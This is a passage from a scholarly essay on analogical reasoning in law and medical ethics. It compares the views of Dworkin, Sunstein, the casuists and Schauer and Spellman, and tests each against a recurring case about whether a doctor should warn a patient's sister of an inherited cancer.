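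So the procedure achieves more than the sceptics suggest. It eliminates one rule and reveals a weakness in another. But whether a judge should keep the sleeping-car decision or the deterrence rationale depends partly on how much she minds thefts from railway passengers and how much she minds making a railway pay for thefts it could not have prevented.

### Dworkin on fit and justification

Brewer lets a judge stop once she has a well-supported rule for the cases in front of her, but Dworkin wants her to go on, at least in principle, to the whole of the law. He thinks judges should decide hard cases by asking what principles of political morality would best justify their community's political structure, from its constitution to the details of its contract law. Nobody could do this, so he invented Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers, to show what it would involve. Real judges justify only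 the parts that seem immediately relevant, but it is always fair to ask whether their conclusions would survive a wider search. O'Brien widened his search a little when he brought in the law of baggage.

Dworkin compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of a single novel. Suppose one of them receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* and has to decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or corrupted by a greedy society. If the chapters about Scrooge's early life rule out natural wickedness, she must read him as corrupted. If they allow both readings, she will pick the one that makes the better novel, and her choice will probably depend on what she believes about real people like Scrooge.

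Legal interpretation has the same two dimensions. A principle has to *fit* the past decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them, and among the principles that fit, the best is the one that shows those decisions in the best moral light. On this view, a feature is relevant if it matters under the principles that best fit and justify the law, so nobody can say whether two cases are relevantly alike without at least a rough idea of those principles. In a later essay, *In Praise of Theory* (1997), Dworkin criticized theory-free analogy directly, arguing that an analogy is only a way to state a conclusion that we must first reach through some theory.

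A judge may have to accept a principle she dislikes because it fits past decisions. Dworkin says that if courts have sided with the manufacturers of defective products in a long, unbroken series of cases, a judge who believes in consumers' rights can't claim to find those rights in the decisions. Reading them that way would make the courts look cynical or confused.

But a principle can justify many past cases and still seem to conflict with others. Dworkin admires Benjamin Cardozo's reinterpretation of the negligence cases. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Cardozo had to decide whether a car maker was liable for a defective wheel to someone who had no contract with the company. In the precedents Alexander lists, judges had allowed such claims over a coffee urn, a bottle of hair wash, a bottle of aerated soda, poison labelled as medicine, and a scaffold. They had rejected them over a carriage,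 a circular saw, an oil lamp, a steam boiler and a soldering lamp. Cardozo's principle was that a maker is liable if the thing is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made. This explains the poison and the scaffold well enough. But a badly made steam boiler can kill people too, so anyone who adopts the principle has to find some other reason for the boiler decision or count it as a mistake.

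Dworkin suggests that a judge might set a rough threshold for how many past decisions a principle can treat as mistakes. Suppose there are twenty decisions on some question, and one principle fits all twenty while another fits only eighteen but seems to her much more just. She can choose the more just principle if she requires a fit with seventeen decisions, but not if she requires nineteen. Dworkin regards the threshold as a rule of thumb, and thinks that a principle that is far better morally may deserve a more lenient test of fit. That seems reasonable, but the judge's values then affect which principles she considers, as well as which of them she prefers.

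A judge sometimes has to choose between two kinds of flaw. Dworkin imagines a place where people can sue doctors and accountants for negligence but the courts have never let them sue lawyers. Someone might defend this on the principle that lawyers owe duties to the court, so it would be unfair to impose a further duty of care to their clients. A judge who thinks this principle wrong can still accept it as part of the law, which makes the law coherent but, in her view, worse. Or she can treat all the decisions about lawyers as mistakes, but then she has to say that her predecessors acted without principle, and she treats the lawyer who loses today differently from all the lawyers before him. Dworkin doesn't offer a formula for comparing these flaws, and he thinks it would be absurd to suppose that lawyers share convictions from which they could deduce the answer.

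### Two judges and the same precedents

Two judges can follow Dworkin's instructions carefully and reach different results. They may differ about fit, for instance because one counts only what earlier courts decided and the other also counts what they said. But Dworkin thinks it would be artificial to explain every disagreement this way. Suppose Judge X thinks people should not walk along roads where drivers usually speed, while Judge Y thinks pedestrians are entitled to assume drivers will obey the law, even when there is good evidence that they won't. If the past cases are consistent with both opinions, X and Y will read different principles into them, and only X will consider it relevant whether most drivers on the road in question were speeding.

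The cancer case can divide them in the same way. The two rationales in the *Tarasoff* opinion, restated as general principles, fit the decision about equally well:

- *The danger principle*: a professional must take reasonable care to protect people whom her own patient endangers.
- *The knowledge principle*: a professional who learns through her work of a grave and avoidable danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to let that person know.

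The danger principle and the knowledge principle also fit the older decisions about contagious disease, in which the patient was a source of danger and the doctor knew something that the family didn't. A wider search of past cases excludes some principles, but not these two. It excludes the principle that *everyone* who knows of a grave danger must give a warning, because the common law does not ordinarily require people to warn others of what a third person may do. It also excludes the principle that confidentiality is absolute, which would make *Tarasoff* itself a mistake.

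A judge who thinks that relatives have a claim to information about a disease they may share will find that the knowledge principle justifies the law better, so she will say that it doesn't matter whether the patient is dangerous. A judge who thinks that people should control what others learn about their bodies, unless they threaten somebody, will prefer the danger principle and say that it matters a great deal. Neither judge has misread *Tarasoff* or skipped a step in the reasoning. Hercules would search further than they can and might find something in the law of privacy or inheritance that counts against one of the principles, but he would still have to decide how serious a flaw it was.

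The view shows that past cases restrict the choice of principle, often quite severely. Its main weakness as an answer to the sceptics is that when several principles fit the cases, the judge has to choose the morally best one, and people who disagreed about that at the start will usually still disagree.

### Being right and reaching agreement

Dworkin accepts that judges hold different political moralities and cannot prove one another wrong, but he denies that this makes their answers merely subjective. That conclusion, he says, requires the further assumption that no statement is true unless someone could in principle demonstrate it to every rational person who understands the language. He knows of no good reason to believe this, and notes that nobody can demonstrate the assumption itself.

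Some ordinary facts can't be proved. Dr Pack either told Robert Batkin that his disease ran in families or he didn't, but both men were dead long before the courts asked. So one person in a disagreement can be right even when they have no way to settle it, though this doesn't show that moral questions have answers of the same kind.

Dworkin also thinks that some questions of interpretation have no right answer, such as whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins. He thinks *Hamlet* is equally good either way, so neither reading is the best one. But he reaches this conclusion by arguing about what makes the play valuable. Someone who says that neither principle is the better reading of *Tarasoff* would have to argue for it in the same way, not just point out that the judges disagree.

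So Dworkin has a good reply to people who infer from disagreement that there is nothing to be right about. But his reply doesn't settle whether the method can bring people to agree. Two doctors may both be certain that the cancer case has a right answer and still disagree about it for the rest of their careers. And two people who have to stage *Hamlet* together can agree to play the couple as lovers even if the text favours neither reading.

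Dworkin considers a related complaint, that it is unfair to treat one judge's answer as final when she cannot prove it to those who disagree. He replies, in effect, that the main alternative is no better, because judges who made the best new rule whenever existing law ran out would also be relying on their own convictions, though about the future instead of the past. This is a fair answer for judges, who have to decide and whose authority doesn't depend on persuading the losing side. It helps less when two doctors on an ethics committee disagree, since neither has authority over the other.

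Brewer claims less for his method. He concedes that reasoners will disagree and that his conditions won't by themselves justify a particular analogy, but he insists that "underdetermination must not be conflated with a lack of rational constraint." *Adams* supports him. A lawyer for the steamboat company could have defended the housing-only rule, but he would have had to explain the baggage cases. No lawyer could have defended the sleeping-place rule without giving up the sleeping-car precedent.

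### How far the method resembles reflective equilibrium

Brewer thinks his procedure is very close to reflective equilibrium, and the mutual adjustment in its fourth stage does resemble it. Alexander quotes the philosopher Howard Klepper, who observes that people usually adjust their mid-level rules, because changing a general theory would force them to change a great deal else. O'Brien's opinion follows this pattern. He found a rule that let him keep both the policy behind the innkeepers' rule and the sleeping-car precedent.

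Alexander identifies three differences that limit the resemblance: whose judgments count, whether a person can revise them, and how much of a past case she can see.

Someone working out her own ethics could decide that the judges in the sleeping-car case had thought too much about railways and too little about passengers, and give their decision hardly any weight. But unless his court was prepared to overrule its own earlier decision, O'Brien had to follow or distinguish it, even if he thought it unwise.

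Alexander describes precedents as fixed points, so that the court in *MacPherson* could neither change nor ignore the earlier judgments about saws and coffee urns. Dworkin's account is less strict, because it lets a judge set some decisions aside as mistakes. But each decision she sets aside makes her justification fit the past decisions less well, even when she is sure that it was a mistake. A committee member who becomes convinced that *Tarasoff* was wrong, by contrast, can give up that judgment, and her principles are no worse for failing to fit it.

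A later judge may need facts that an earlier judge left out. Alexander imagines an opinion that says only that John Doe made a valid agreement with Jane Roe, broke it, and must pay. A later judge who thinks Doe's reason for breaking the agreement matters can't learn it from the opinion. Similarly, O'Brien mentions the locked door and fastened windows because he thought security mattered, but he doesn't say whether the *Drew* had a safe where passengers could leave their money. A judge who thought a careful traveller would have used one couldn't tell whether *Adams* supported her view.

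In ethics people can imagine the facts that a case leaves out, but those who start from a shared verdict risk imagining different facts. One doctor may picture a psychologist who was certain that Poddar would kill, while another pictures one who merely ought to have realized it. Both say that the psychologist should have warned Tatiana, but they are judging different cases.

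## The view that shared low-level reasons are enough

Dworkin asks judges to find the best principle behind past cases, but two doctors who disagree about confidentiality will usually disagree about that principle too. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that people can often decide cases without agreeing on such a principle. Those divided over liberty, equality or welfare may still agree on the outcome of a case and on a modest reason for it. They can then apply that reason to the next case without reopening the deeper dispute.

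Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. The parties agree on a result and on a "low-level" explanation for it, but leave open why the explanation is a good one. "Low-level" is a comparative term, like "big" or "old". Utilitarianism and Kant's moral theory are at the high end. People who give a low-level reason don't claim that it comes from any such theory, and people with different theories can accept it. For example, drivers may agree that a speed limit of sixty miles an hour makes sense and applies to a man called Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment.

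Political philosophers often hope that people who disagree about details will agree on abstract principles. Sunstein accepts that this happens. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. But that kind of agreement does little to help a judge decide an abortion case, so Sunstein looks for agreement about particular cases instead.

His best example concerns the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission, who had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence connecting fine differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented. On why the commission hadn't worked out a rational scheme, Justice Stephen Breyer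 said, "The short answer to that is: we couldn't." As a compromise, the commissioners mostly used the average of what judges had imposed in the past, and gave modest reasons where they departed from it.

The commissioners could use the average without having to think it ideal. But Sunstein notes that past sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice, and guidelines based on them would then preserve it.

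### Why a divided society might prefer it

Some of Sunstein's reasons are practical. Judges have many cases and little time, and they sit with colleagues who don't share their philosophy. They also have to accept most past decisions, whereas an ambitious theorist would have to reject many of them to make the rest coherent.

Other reasons have to do with respect. When a court rejects someone's claim on a narrow ground, it doesn't tell him that his deepest convictions are false, and he may still win a different case by appealing to them. Sunstein writes that such losers "lose a decision, but not the world." For the same reason, he thought that judges who wanted to uphold the right to abortion, as the Supreme Court still did in 1994, should if possible avoid denying that a fetus is a human being.

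He also suspects that any single theory of a large area of law will be wrong. He thinks people value things in different ways, which no single scale can capture, so a theory on which free speech exists only to serve democracy will conflict with firm judgments about particular cases. He therefore refuses to call low-level agreement a second-best for people too busy or too confused to do philosophy.

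Most of these arguments are about judges and apply less well to a hospital ethics committee, which may have time for some theory when it has only one patient to discuss. Sunstein says that analogy may settle less in morality than in law, because people may have no precedents they all accept and can revise any they do. The argument from respect carries over best, because a Catholic doctor and a utilitarian doctor have to keep working together, and that is easier if neither has had to win an argument about the foundations of ethics.

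Critics in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham complain that analogy ties people to the institutions they have inherited. Sunstein answers that this depends on the cases they start from. After the Supreme Court ended racial segregation in schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, other courts reasoned by analogy from that decision to end segregation elsewhere. But he concedes that agreement on an analogy doesn't make it a good one. Officials might all wrongly agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces.

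### A brooch, some banknotes and two gold rings

Alexander, though a critic of the view, illustrates it well with three English cases about lost property. In *Bridges v. Hawkesworth* (1851), someone found banknotes on the floor of a shop, and the court awarded them to the finder rather than the shopkeeper. In *South Staffordshire Water Co. v. Sharman* (1896), someone found two gold rings at the bottom of a pool, and the court awarded them to the landowner. In *Hannah v. Peel* (1945), someone found a brooch in a crevice on top of a window frame, in a requisitioned house whose owner had never lived there. The court awarded it to the finder.

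A follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, a follower of Rawls, and a follower of Bentham might argue about the brooch before the court has ruled. They have no common theory of property and aren't going to reach one. Alexander argues on Sunstein's behalf that they can still agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than like the rings.

They could even agree on a reason. Suppose they all accept that the owner of a place has the better claim to things lost there only if he has actually had charge of it. The Nozickian might accept this because an owner who never took hold of the brooch never acquired it. The follower of Rawls might like a simple public rule that gives no automatic advantage to people who own buildings. The Benthamite might want to reward whoever brings a lost thing back into use. Assuming the landowner had charge of his pool and a shopkeeper has much less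 charge of what his customers drop, the reason fits both earlier cases. It also extends to new ones. If a guest finds a ring behind a window frame in a house where the owner has lived for twenty years, all three can say that it goes to the owner without discussing what property is for.

This agreement is a real achievement, but our three theorists reached it because they all happened to think that who had charge of the place mattered more than whether the object was hidden. The rings lay hidden under water and the brooch in a crevice, whereas the notes were on an open floor. If concealment matters more, the brooch is like the rings, and the owner of the house should have it. The two earlier cases don't settle which matters more, because they differ in both respects.

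Alexander calls Sunstein's account "spare and conclusory" here, because in it people somehow just grasp the reason that makes two cases alike. The complaint is fair if the account is meant to show that the reason is correct, but less damaging if it is meant to explain how people with different philosophies agree. They often do share such judgments, and some comparisons are so familiar that nobody argues for them. Sunstein's example is the likeness between sex and race discrimination, which people once disputed and lawyers now mostly take for granted.

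### Finding the principle

Sunstein breaks legal analogy into five steps. One of his shorter examples goes through them like this:

1. In the source case, an employer fires a worker for agreeing to serve on a jury.
2. In the target case, an employer fires a worker for refusing to commit perjury.
3. The law forbids the first dismissal.
4. A low-level principle explains why, perhaps that an employer cannot require an employee to commit a crime.
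5. The same principle covers the second dismissal, so the law should forbid that as well.

Nobody needed a theory of labour markets to get from the first line to the last. But perhaps the law protects the juror for a different reason from the one in the fourth line, namely that employers should not punish people for helping the courts. That principle explains the source case just as well and leads to the same conclusion about perjury. The two differ if an employer fires a woman for volunteering evidence that no law required her to give, since she helped the court but would have committed no crime by staying at home.

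Sunstein has changed his emphasis on this point over the years. His 1993 article, *On Analogical Reasoning*, mainly defended analogy against its critics. Alexander quotes his claim that, at least in law, analogy has "distinctive advantages over forms of thought that seem to be far superior." The lectures, which revise and extend that article, present analogy, along with rules, as a way for a divided society to reach decisions. In their account, people *discover* the principle in the fourth step while thinking the cases through.

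Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, argued that computers of the time could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the normative principle that links or separates cases. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, calls the fourth step, identifying this principle, the crucial and most difficult one. He now describes the principle as "announced, created, or discovered", and no longer includes in the step itself the requirement that it be low-level.

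The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, because the lectures already say that lawyers have to construct their categories. But the word "created" matters, because if a judge may create the principle, we can ask what entitles her to create this one, which is what the sceptics were asking. Sunstein replies that incompletely theorized agreements often make the step manageable. This is true where people already share a low-level reason, as our three theorists did, but avoiding high theory won't give people a shared reason if they don't have one.

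The judges in *Smith v. United States* (1993) relied on low-level reasons and still disagreed. A federal law set a minimum sentence of thirty years for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale. Smith had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine, and his sentence depended on whether that counted as using it. On Sunstein's reading, the majority thought the trade was relevantly like using the gun as a weapon, because bartering a gun puts it among criminals and so endangers lives. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it was relevantly different, because Smith had not threatened to shoot anybody. The two sides disagreed about which low-level reason lay behind the statute, and neither offered a theory of punishment.

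### Two doctors who agree until the fourth case

By definition, an incompletely theorized agreement includes a shared reason as well as a shared verdict. But some of Sunstein's examples need only the shared verdict. He points out that people support protecting endangered species for very different reasons. Some think we have obligations to nature, some worry about the stability of ecosystems, and some hope that obscure species will provide medicines. They can all vote for the same law. Now suppose biologists find a rare beetle that does nothing noticeable for its ecosystem and contains no useful chemicals. People who think we have obligations to nature will want to save it, but people who were hoping for medicines may see no reason to.

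The cancer case can divide a hospital committee in the same way. Suppose an oncologist and a psychiatrist both think somebody should have warned Tatiana Tarasoff. The oncologist thinks so because a warning could have prevented a terrible harm, and the psychiatrist because the patient himself created the danger and so had no right to his therapist's silence.

The second case is about a man with infectious tuberculosis who won't tell the wife he lives with. Both doctors say she must know. The third is about a school bus driver who has begun to have seizures and hasn't told his employer. Both say somebody must tell the employer. Having agreed on all three cases, the doctors might write down a policy that a doctor who knows someone is in serious danger must warn that person or whoever can protect them. The policy is a low-level reason by Sunstein's standards, and both doctors sincerely accept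 it.

The fourth patient has an inherited cancer and forbids his doctor to tell his sister. The oncologist wants to warn her because a test could save her life, but the psychiatrist doesn't, because the patient has done nothing to endanger her. Both can correctly cite the three earlier cases, since in each one the patient created the danger and a warning could have prevented the harm. The doctors therefore never had to find out which feature mattered to them, and they could not have learned it from more cases with both features.

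Their written policy doesn't help much, because the psychiatrist can restate it without giving up any of the three verdicts. He will say that by "danger" he meant danger from a patient, or that he would have worded the policy more carefully if he had thought of this case. As Alexander describes Sunstein's account, a later court can do the same, because past cases bind it only by their results and it may replace the reasons that earlier judges gave.

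The two doctors may not even disagree about liberty or welfare. The psychiatrist could be a utilitarian who believes that people will avoid genetic tests if doctors talk to their families. The oncologist could care most about liberty, including the sister's liberty to make informed decisions about her own body. So a committee that settled the theoretical questions first might still be unable to agree about this patient. This supports Sunstein's doubts about high theory, but it also means that a low-level disagreement can be just as hard to resolve.

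Sunstein accepts that people sometimes really do disagree, but says that comparing cases can at least show them where and why. The doctors could have learned this earlier, in perhaps half an hour and with no patient waiting for the answer, by discussing the invented case in which Poddar reports a friend's plan to kill Tatiana. The psychiatrist would then have had to say whether his view really required the patient to be dangerous.

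### What the committee can do when it has to decide

The committee could try to decide the case narrowly. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that when people disagree on an abstraction they "move to a level of greater particularity." The doctors would stop arguing about patients in general and look more closely at this one. Perhaps, when he was tested, he signed a form that allowed the clinic to contact his relatives about a serious result. The oncologist and the psychiatrist could both accept that as a reason to warn the sister, and they would then agree on a reason as well as a verdict.

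But this decision depends on a signed form, and next month's patient may not have signed one. The committee would then warn one sister and not another because of a form, which the oncologist will think is a poor reason for treating them differently. The narrow decision also leaves the disagreement unresolved, so the committee will need another fact that happens to settle the next case.

A court could also leave the question open. Sunstein approves of a 1986 Kentucky decision that did something like this. The state had banned the sale of babies, and the court had to decide whether the ban covered a contract with a surrogate mother. The majority saw a plausible difference, since the child would not exist without the contract, and the legislators had not considered surrogacy when they wrote the ban. The judges therefore declined to apply it and left the matter to the legislature. The contract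 was lawful in the meantime, and this was what mattered to the dissenting judges, who thought surrogacy carried all the dangers of selling babies.

If our committee refers its question to a national body and the doctor says nothing until the answer comes, the psychiatrist gets his way in the meantime. This may not matter if the sister is twenty and screening would start at thirty-five, because the doctor can spend some of those years trying to persuade her patient. If the sister is forty and may already have a tumour, a delayed warning could come too late to help her. Even then there is some reason to wait, since the doctor can break her silence later but can't take back a warning. That is a reason to prefer a short delay to a hasty disclosure, but it doesn't help the committee decide how short the delay should be.

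If neither of these works, the doctors can go deeper, but only as far as the case requires. Sunstein wants judges to have "a presumption rather than a taboo" against high-level theory. He accepts that some cases cannot be decided, or cannot be decided well, without a good deal of it. The oncologist might ask why it matters who created the danger. The psychiatrist might answer that a man loses his claim to secrecy by threatening others, but not by being ill. The oncologist might reply that the claim covers facts about the patient, and that the mutation is probably a fact about his sister too. This reasoning is more abstract than what they began with, but it is far from a theory of liberty, and it might persuade the psychiatrist.

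If it does not, the two doctors would need a more general account of what people may keep private about their bodies and what relatives owe each other. Dworkin thought judges should do roughly this kind of work from the start. But it takes time and may well produce the quarrel the doctors had hoped to avoid. Sunstein also advises judges to adopt a fuller theory only when they are very sure that it is right, and neither doctor is likely to be that sure by the end of their meeting.

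A committee with a third member can always vote, but a vote produces a verdict without a shared reason. This happened in *Tarasoff*, where Justice Mosk agreed with the result but rejected part of the majority's reasoning. Sunstein adds in a footnote that, in a body with several members, the result may depend arbitrarily on the order in which questions come up, and that a strong commitment to precedent makes this worse.

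Suppose the third member is a nurse with no settled view, who follows the committee's earlier decisions where they apply and her sympathies where they don't. If a case like that of Poddar's friend comes up first, she sympathizes with the young woman and votes with the oncologist to warn her. The committee has then decided that the patient need not be the source of the danger, so she later votes to warn the cancer patient's sister. If the cancer patient's case comes up first and he begs for silence, she votes with the psychiatrist. The committee has then decided that the danger must come from the patient, so she later votes against a duty to warn the young woman about the friend's plan.

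## The view that trained judgment sees similarity directly

Sunstein argues that people who compare two cases look for a principle, even a modest one, that connects them. Other writers think experienced people can often skip this step. They say that a good doctor or judge may correctly recognize that a new case is like an old one before she can state any principle that covers both.

In medical ethics this idea belongs to *casuistry*, moral reasoning that compares new cases with clear paradigm cases instead of starting from general principles. Early modern Jesuits practised it, and it acquired a bad name. Richard Miller's summary of his book *Casuistry and Modern Ethics* (1996) lists excessive permissiveness and "ideological blindness" among the faults people mocked. The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived it in 1988 with *The Abuse of Casuistry*.

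### Working outwards from a clear case

Jonsen and Toulmin think people are surer about some particular cases than about any theory that might explain them. In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras (1994) gives the example of the Nazi doctors who killed prisoners in experiments on hypothermia. Most people are more certain that this was wrong than of any account of why, and would give up a moral theory that approved of it. A case this clear can serve as a *paradigm*.

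Suppose the director of a nursing home plans to film some patients with Alzheimer's disease at meals to find out why they refuse to eat. The patients cannot consent, and the Nazi doctors' victims did not consent either. A casuist then asks about the *circumstances*: who the subjects are, what the researchers do to them, where and when. These patients are not captives, and the researchers would film them eating rather than immerse them in freezing water. Their families have agreed, and an ethics committee oversees the work. The study may be so far from the paradigm that the director can go ahead without the patients' consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* (2010) explains that casuists grow less confident in a judgment as the case moves away from the decisive features of the paradigm.

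Many hard cases lie between two paradigms. *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), also by Arras, describes Robert Johnson, a ten-month-old boy born at twenty-eight weeks who had spent his whole life in intensive care. He was on a ventilator, had suffered strokes and seizures, and could not absorb enough food to grow. His doctors had begun to feel that they were torturing him for no good reason, but his parents wanted everything done.

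A casuist would start with the details and then list the maxims people usually cite in such a case, such as that parents should normally make medical decisions for their children and that doctors need not offer futile treatment. A maxim creates a *presumption*, which holds unless the circumstances defeat it. The casuist next looks for a clear case on each side. The clear case for letting parents decide is one where they are well informed and well-meaning, and nobody questions their right to do so. The clear case against came from the hospital's own experience. Some years earlier, parents who said it was God's will had demanded surgery for a baby with a fatal chromosomal disorder whose intestines lay outside its body. The whole medical team refused, because the operation would have caused long suffering without compensating benefit. The team now judged Robert's case to be closer to that one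 than to the ordinary case, so the presumption in favour of his parents no longer held.

Jonsen names the parts of this method in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991). He calls the structure of a single case its *morphology* and the arrangement of similar cases in a series their *taxonomy*. *Kinetics* is the way one case affects our judgment of others, so that an exceptional case can become a paradigm. For example, the case of the baby with the chromosomal disorder was at first a difficult decision but became the standard for later ones.

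The casuists' favourite evidence comes from the American national commission on research with human subjects, on which Jonsen served and which Toulmin advised. Its members differed in religion and philosophy, but by discussing cases they agreed on contentious subjects such as research on children and prisoners. They wrote down their general principles only at the end. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from two participants who then built a theory on the experience. *Casuistry as bioethical method* (2001) examined whether everyday moral reasoning works in the same way. The general practitioners in that study told stories about patients when they discussed moral problems, but they made little use of paradigm cases, which are meant to keep the method's comparisons consistent.

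### How far the cancer case is from *Tarasoff*

Casuists disagree about what principles are for. Toulmin thought they only remind people of what mattered in past decisions and cannot justify a new one. Arras objects that this requires a kind of "immaculate perception", because a casuist who puts a case in one series instead of another must already have some idea of what is morally relevant. Jonsen largely accepts the point. He treats a paradigm as a case in which some principle applies especially clearly, and the principle shows which features to look for in the next case.

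The cancer case shows why he needs to accept it. *Tarasoff* can serve as the paradigm of a duty to warn. The paradigm of a duty to keep silent can be a patient whose doctors cured him of syphilis years ago and who doesn't want his sister to know. She is easy to identify, but she faces no harm, a warning would not help her, and her brother is no danger to her. The cancer case differs from *Tarasoff* in one of our four features, the dangerous patient, and from the syphilis case in two, the serious harm and the useful warning. If every feature counts equally, it is closer to *Tarasoff*.

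But nobody has to weigh these differences equally. Let *h*, *u* and *d* be the weights that someone gives to the serious harm, the useful warning and the dangerous patient. The cancer case is at a distance of *d* from *Tarasoff* and *h* + *u* from the syphilis case, so it is closer to the syphilis case, which favors silence, whenever *d* is greater than *h* + *u*. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, the doctor should warn the sister, and with 1, 1 and 3, she should not. Real judgments are less tidy, since one feature can change the importance of another. But two casuists can still agree on both paradigms and on every circumstance, and disagree about which paradigm the new case is closer to. An experienced doctor may sense how close it is without calculating, but what she senses depends on how much each difference matters to her.

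### Seeing a likeness without stating a rule

Lloyd Weinreb, who disagrees with Posner about the steamboat case, defends a similar view of legal analogy. He thinks past experience is what allows a lawyer to compare a ship's cabin with a room at an inn without a general rule, though this ability may feel like a mysterious intuition. A lawyer who has read hundreds of cases about inns, ships and railways has learned what tends to matter in them.

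The philosopher Katharina Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, asks why we should think that such intuitions come only from experience of *legal* reasons. They might also come from a judge's politics, biases or mood. A judge who once lost his wallet on a night train also has relevant experience of a kind, but Weinreb's view requires experience of legal reasons. If the judge can't say what his sense of similarity rests on, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell which kind of experience it comes from.

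The law professors Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, take a position between Weinreb and the sceptics. They agree with the sceptics that two things are alike only in the light of some principle, rule or goal. But they don't think people consciously retrieve the principle and then apply it. Psychological research suggests that people who draw analogies go straight from one case to another. The principle is so embedded in their thinking that they don't notice it.

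This view's best example is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the British counterpart of *MacPherson v. Buick*. The case concerned a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer, and the question was whether a manufacturer was liable to a consumer who had bought nothing from it directly. Few people would connect the snail with the defective car wheel in *MacPherson*, but an expert in negligence law would see the connection almost at once, even if *MacPherson* had not yet come to court. Neither the drinker nor the driver could discover the defect, because the drinker could not see through the bottle's dark glass and the driver could not see into the workings of the car. The expert would not have to recite a principle about hidden defects to notice this, but she would not notice it without years of study.

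They compare such an expert with a musician who hears that a note is sharp, or a chess player who sees a good move, without thinking through the principles of hearing or chess. The comparison makes it plausible that experts judge this way, but ethics has no comparable way to check their judgments. A tuning device can confirm that the note was sharp, and the chess player will find out whether her move was good. If a doctor sees the cancer case as another *Tarasoff* and her warning saves the sister's life, the psychiatrist can still say that the doctor wronged her patient.

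The psychological finding also leaves the sceptics' question about justification unanswered. But it weakens the suspicion that a judge who reports a likeness but no rule must be hiding a rule, since she may be truthfully describing how the case seemed to her.

### Whether anyone is an expert in analogy

Schauer and Spellman find no evidence that lawyers are better than other people at comparing cases in general. If they were, we might trust their sense of similarity on any subject, including medical ethics. In the experiments they cite, learning to solve a problem in one field appears not to help people solve a problem from another field with an analogous solution. A 1988 study of graduate students found that legal training had no statistically significant effect on verbal reasoning, which the researchers tested partly with analogies.

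Students who compare several examples in a subject, or learn names for the relations between the parts of those examples, become better at seeing past superficial likenesses in that subject. A negligence lawyer sees what the snail case and the car case have in common because she knows about negligence, but she may have no special skill at comparing patients.

Experts may even rely on analogy less than beginners do, because they know the theory and can apply it directly. Schauer and Spellman admit that the evidence for this is thin. They cite a study of architects, but in the sentence they quote, experts would attend to abstract relations and novices would tend to fixate on the details of an example. That sounds more like a difference in how people use analogies than in how often they use them. Schauer and Spellman also note that nobody had directly studied whether training specifically in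 analogical reasoning makes people better at it in general. So the research gives no reason to believe that general expertise in analogy exists, but it doesn't rule it out.

### What different specialists notice

If perceived similarity depends on what a person knows, people with different training should notice different likenesses, without any of them necessarily reasoning badly. A psychiatrist who studied *Tarasoff* as a student may ask whom the cancer patient endangers. A specialist in infectious disease, used to tracing contacts, may think of the wife of a man with tuberculosis. A geneticist, used to drawing family trees, may see one patient's result as a result for his sister as well. The Florida judges in *Pate* relied on a decision that mentioned a lawyer's obligation to the intended beneficiaries of a will, a comparison that probably would not have occurred to any of these three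 doctors.

Each of these likenesses is real. The specialists disagree at first partly because different cases come to mind, and they can address this by telling each other which ones. The psychiatrist may never have considered that a genetic test is in a sense about two people, and he may change his mind once the geneticist says so. If he does, their disagreement came from what each had happened to remember.

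But he may also say that he sees the likeness and still thinks a man who has endangered nobody is entitled to confidentiality. He is considering the same cases as the geneticist but weighs them differently. More training in genetics might make him better at explaining inheritance to patients, but it is hard to see why it would change his view of what a blameless man may keep private.

### Who gets to describe the case

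People usually learn about a case from someone who has already chosen what to mention. Arras shows how much this choice matters by telling the same story twice. In his short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis insists on wandering around a public hospital in the Bronx, where he may infect other people. The question seems to be whether the hospital may lock him in his room.

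In the longer version, the man's room is very cold and the hospital is short of blankets. Someone has promised him a television and a telephone, and when neither arrives he goes to look for them. Nurses take away his clothes to stop him wandering, and after he is found in the hall again a guard handcuffs his hands and feet to the bed. His doctor, who is pregnant and has no adequate mask, has never seen or spoken to him. He refuses one antibiotic when the staff inject it into a muscle, which hurts, but accepts it through a vein. The danger remains in this version, because he may still be infectious and he later starts pulling out his drips. But a reader of the short version will probably think of quarantine cases, while a reader of the longer one may also think of cases in which hospitals mistreated patients.

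Arras thinks the nurses and junior doctors would have given roughly the short version. They need not have been dishonest, because they were frightened of a lethal infection and described what frightened them.

In an earlier thesis also called *Reasoning by Precedent*, Stevens (2016) argues that something similar happens whenever people argue from a precedent. An analogy presents one thing to make someone see another in a new way. By choosing how to describe the old case, a speaker draws attention to the similarities she considers relevant. In court, the later judge usually learns about the old case from the earlier judge's opinion, and so sees it with that judge's emphasis.

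Our two doctors could both describe *Tarasoff* accurately and still do this. The oncologist might say that a professional knew a young woman was in mortal danger and let her come home without warning her. The psychiatrist might say that a man told his therapist he would commit a murder and then committed it. Anyone who hears the oncologist's version will find the cancer case much more similar to *Tarasoff* than someone who hears the psychiatrist's.

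Stevens thinks a judge can guard against the influence of whoever wrote the opinion. In her view, the judge should first read the argument for following the precedent charitably, to see what makes it persuasive, and then ask critical questions, such as whether the cases are similar in a legally relevant way and whether some difference calls for another result. In the later article, Stevens argues that this is a reason to keep analogy in legal reasoning, because it makes a judge consider the strongest case for following the precedent and helps her notice possible grounds for distinguishing it. The advice seems good, and a hospital committee could use it. But deciding whether a difference is relevant requires some view about relevance, and two careful judges may have different views.

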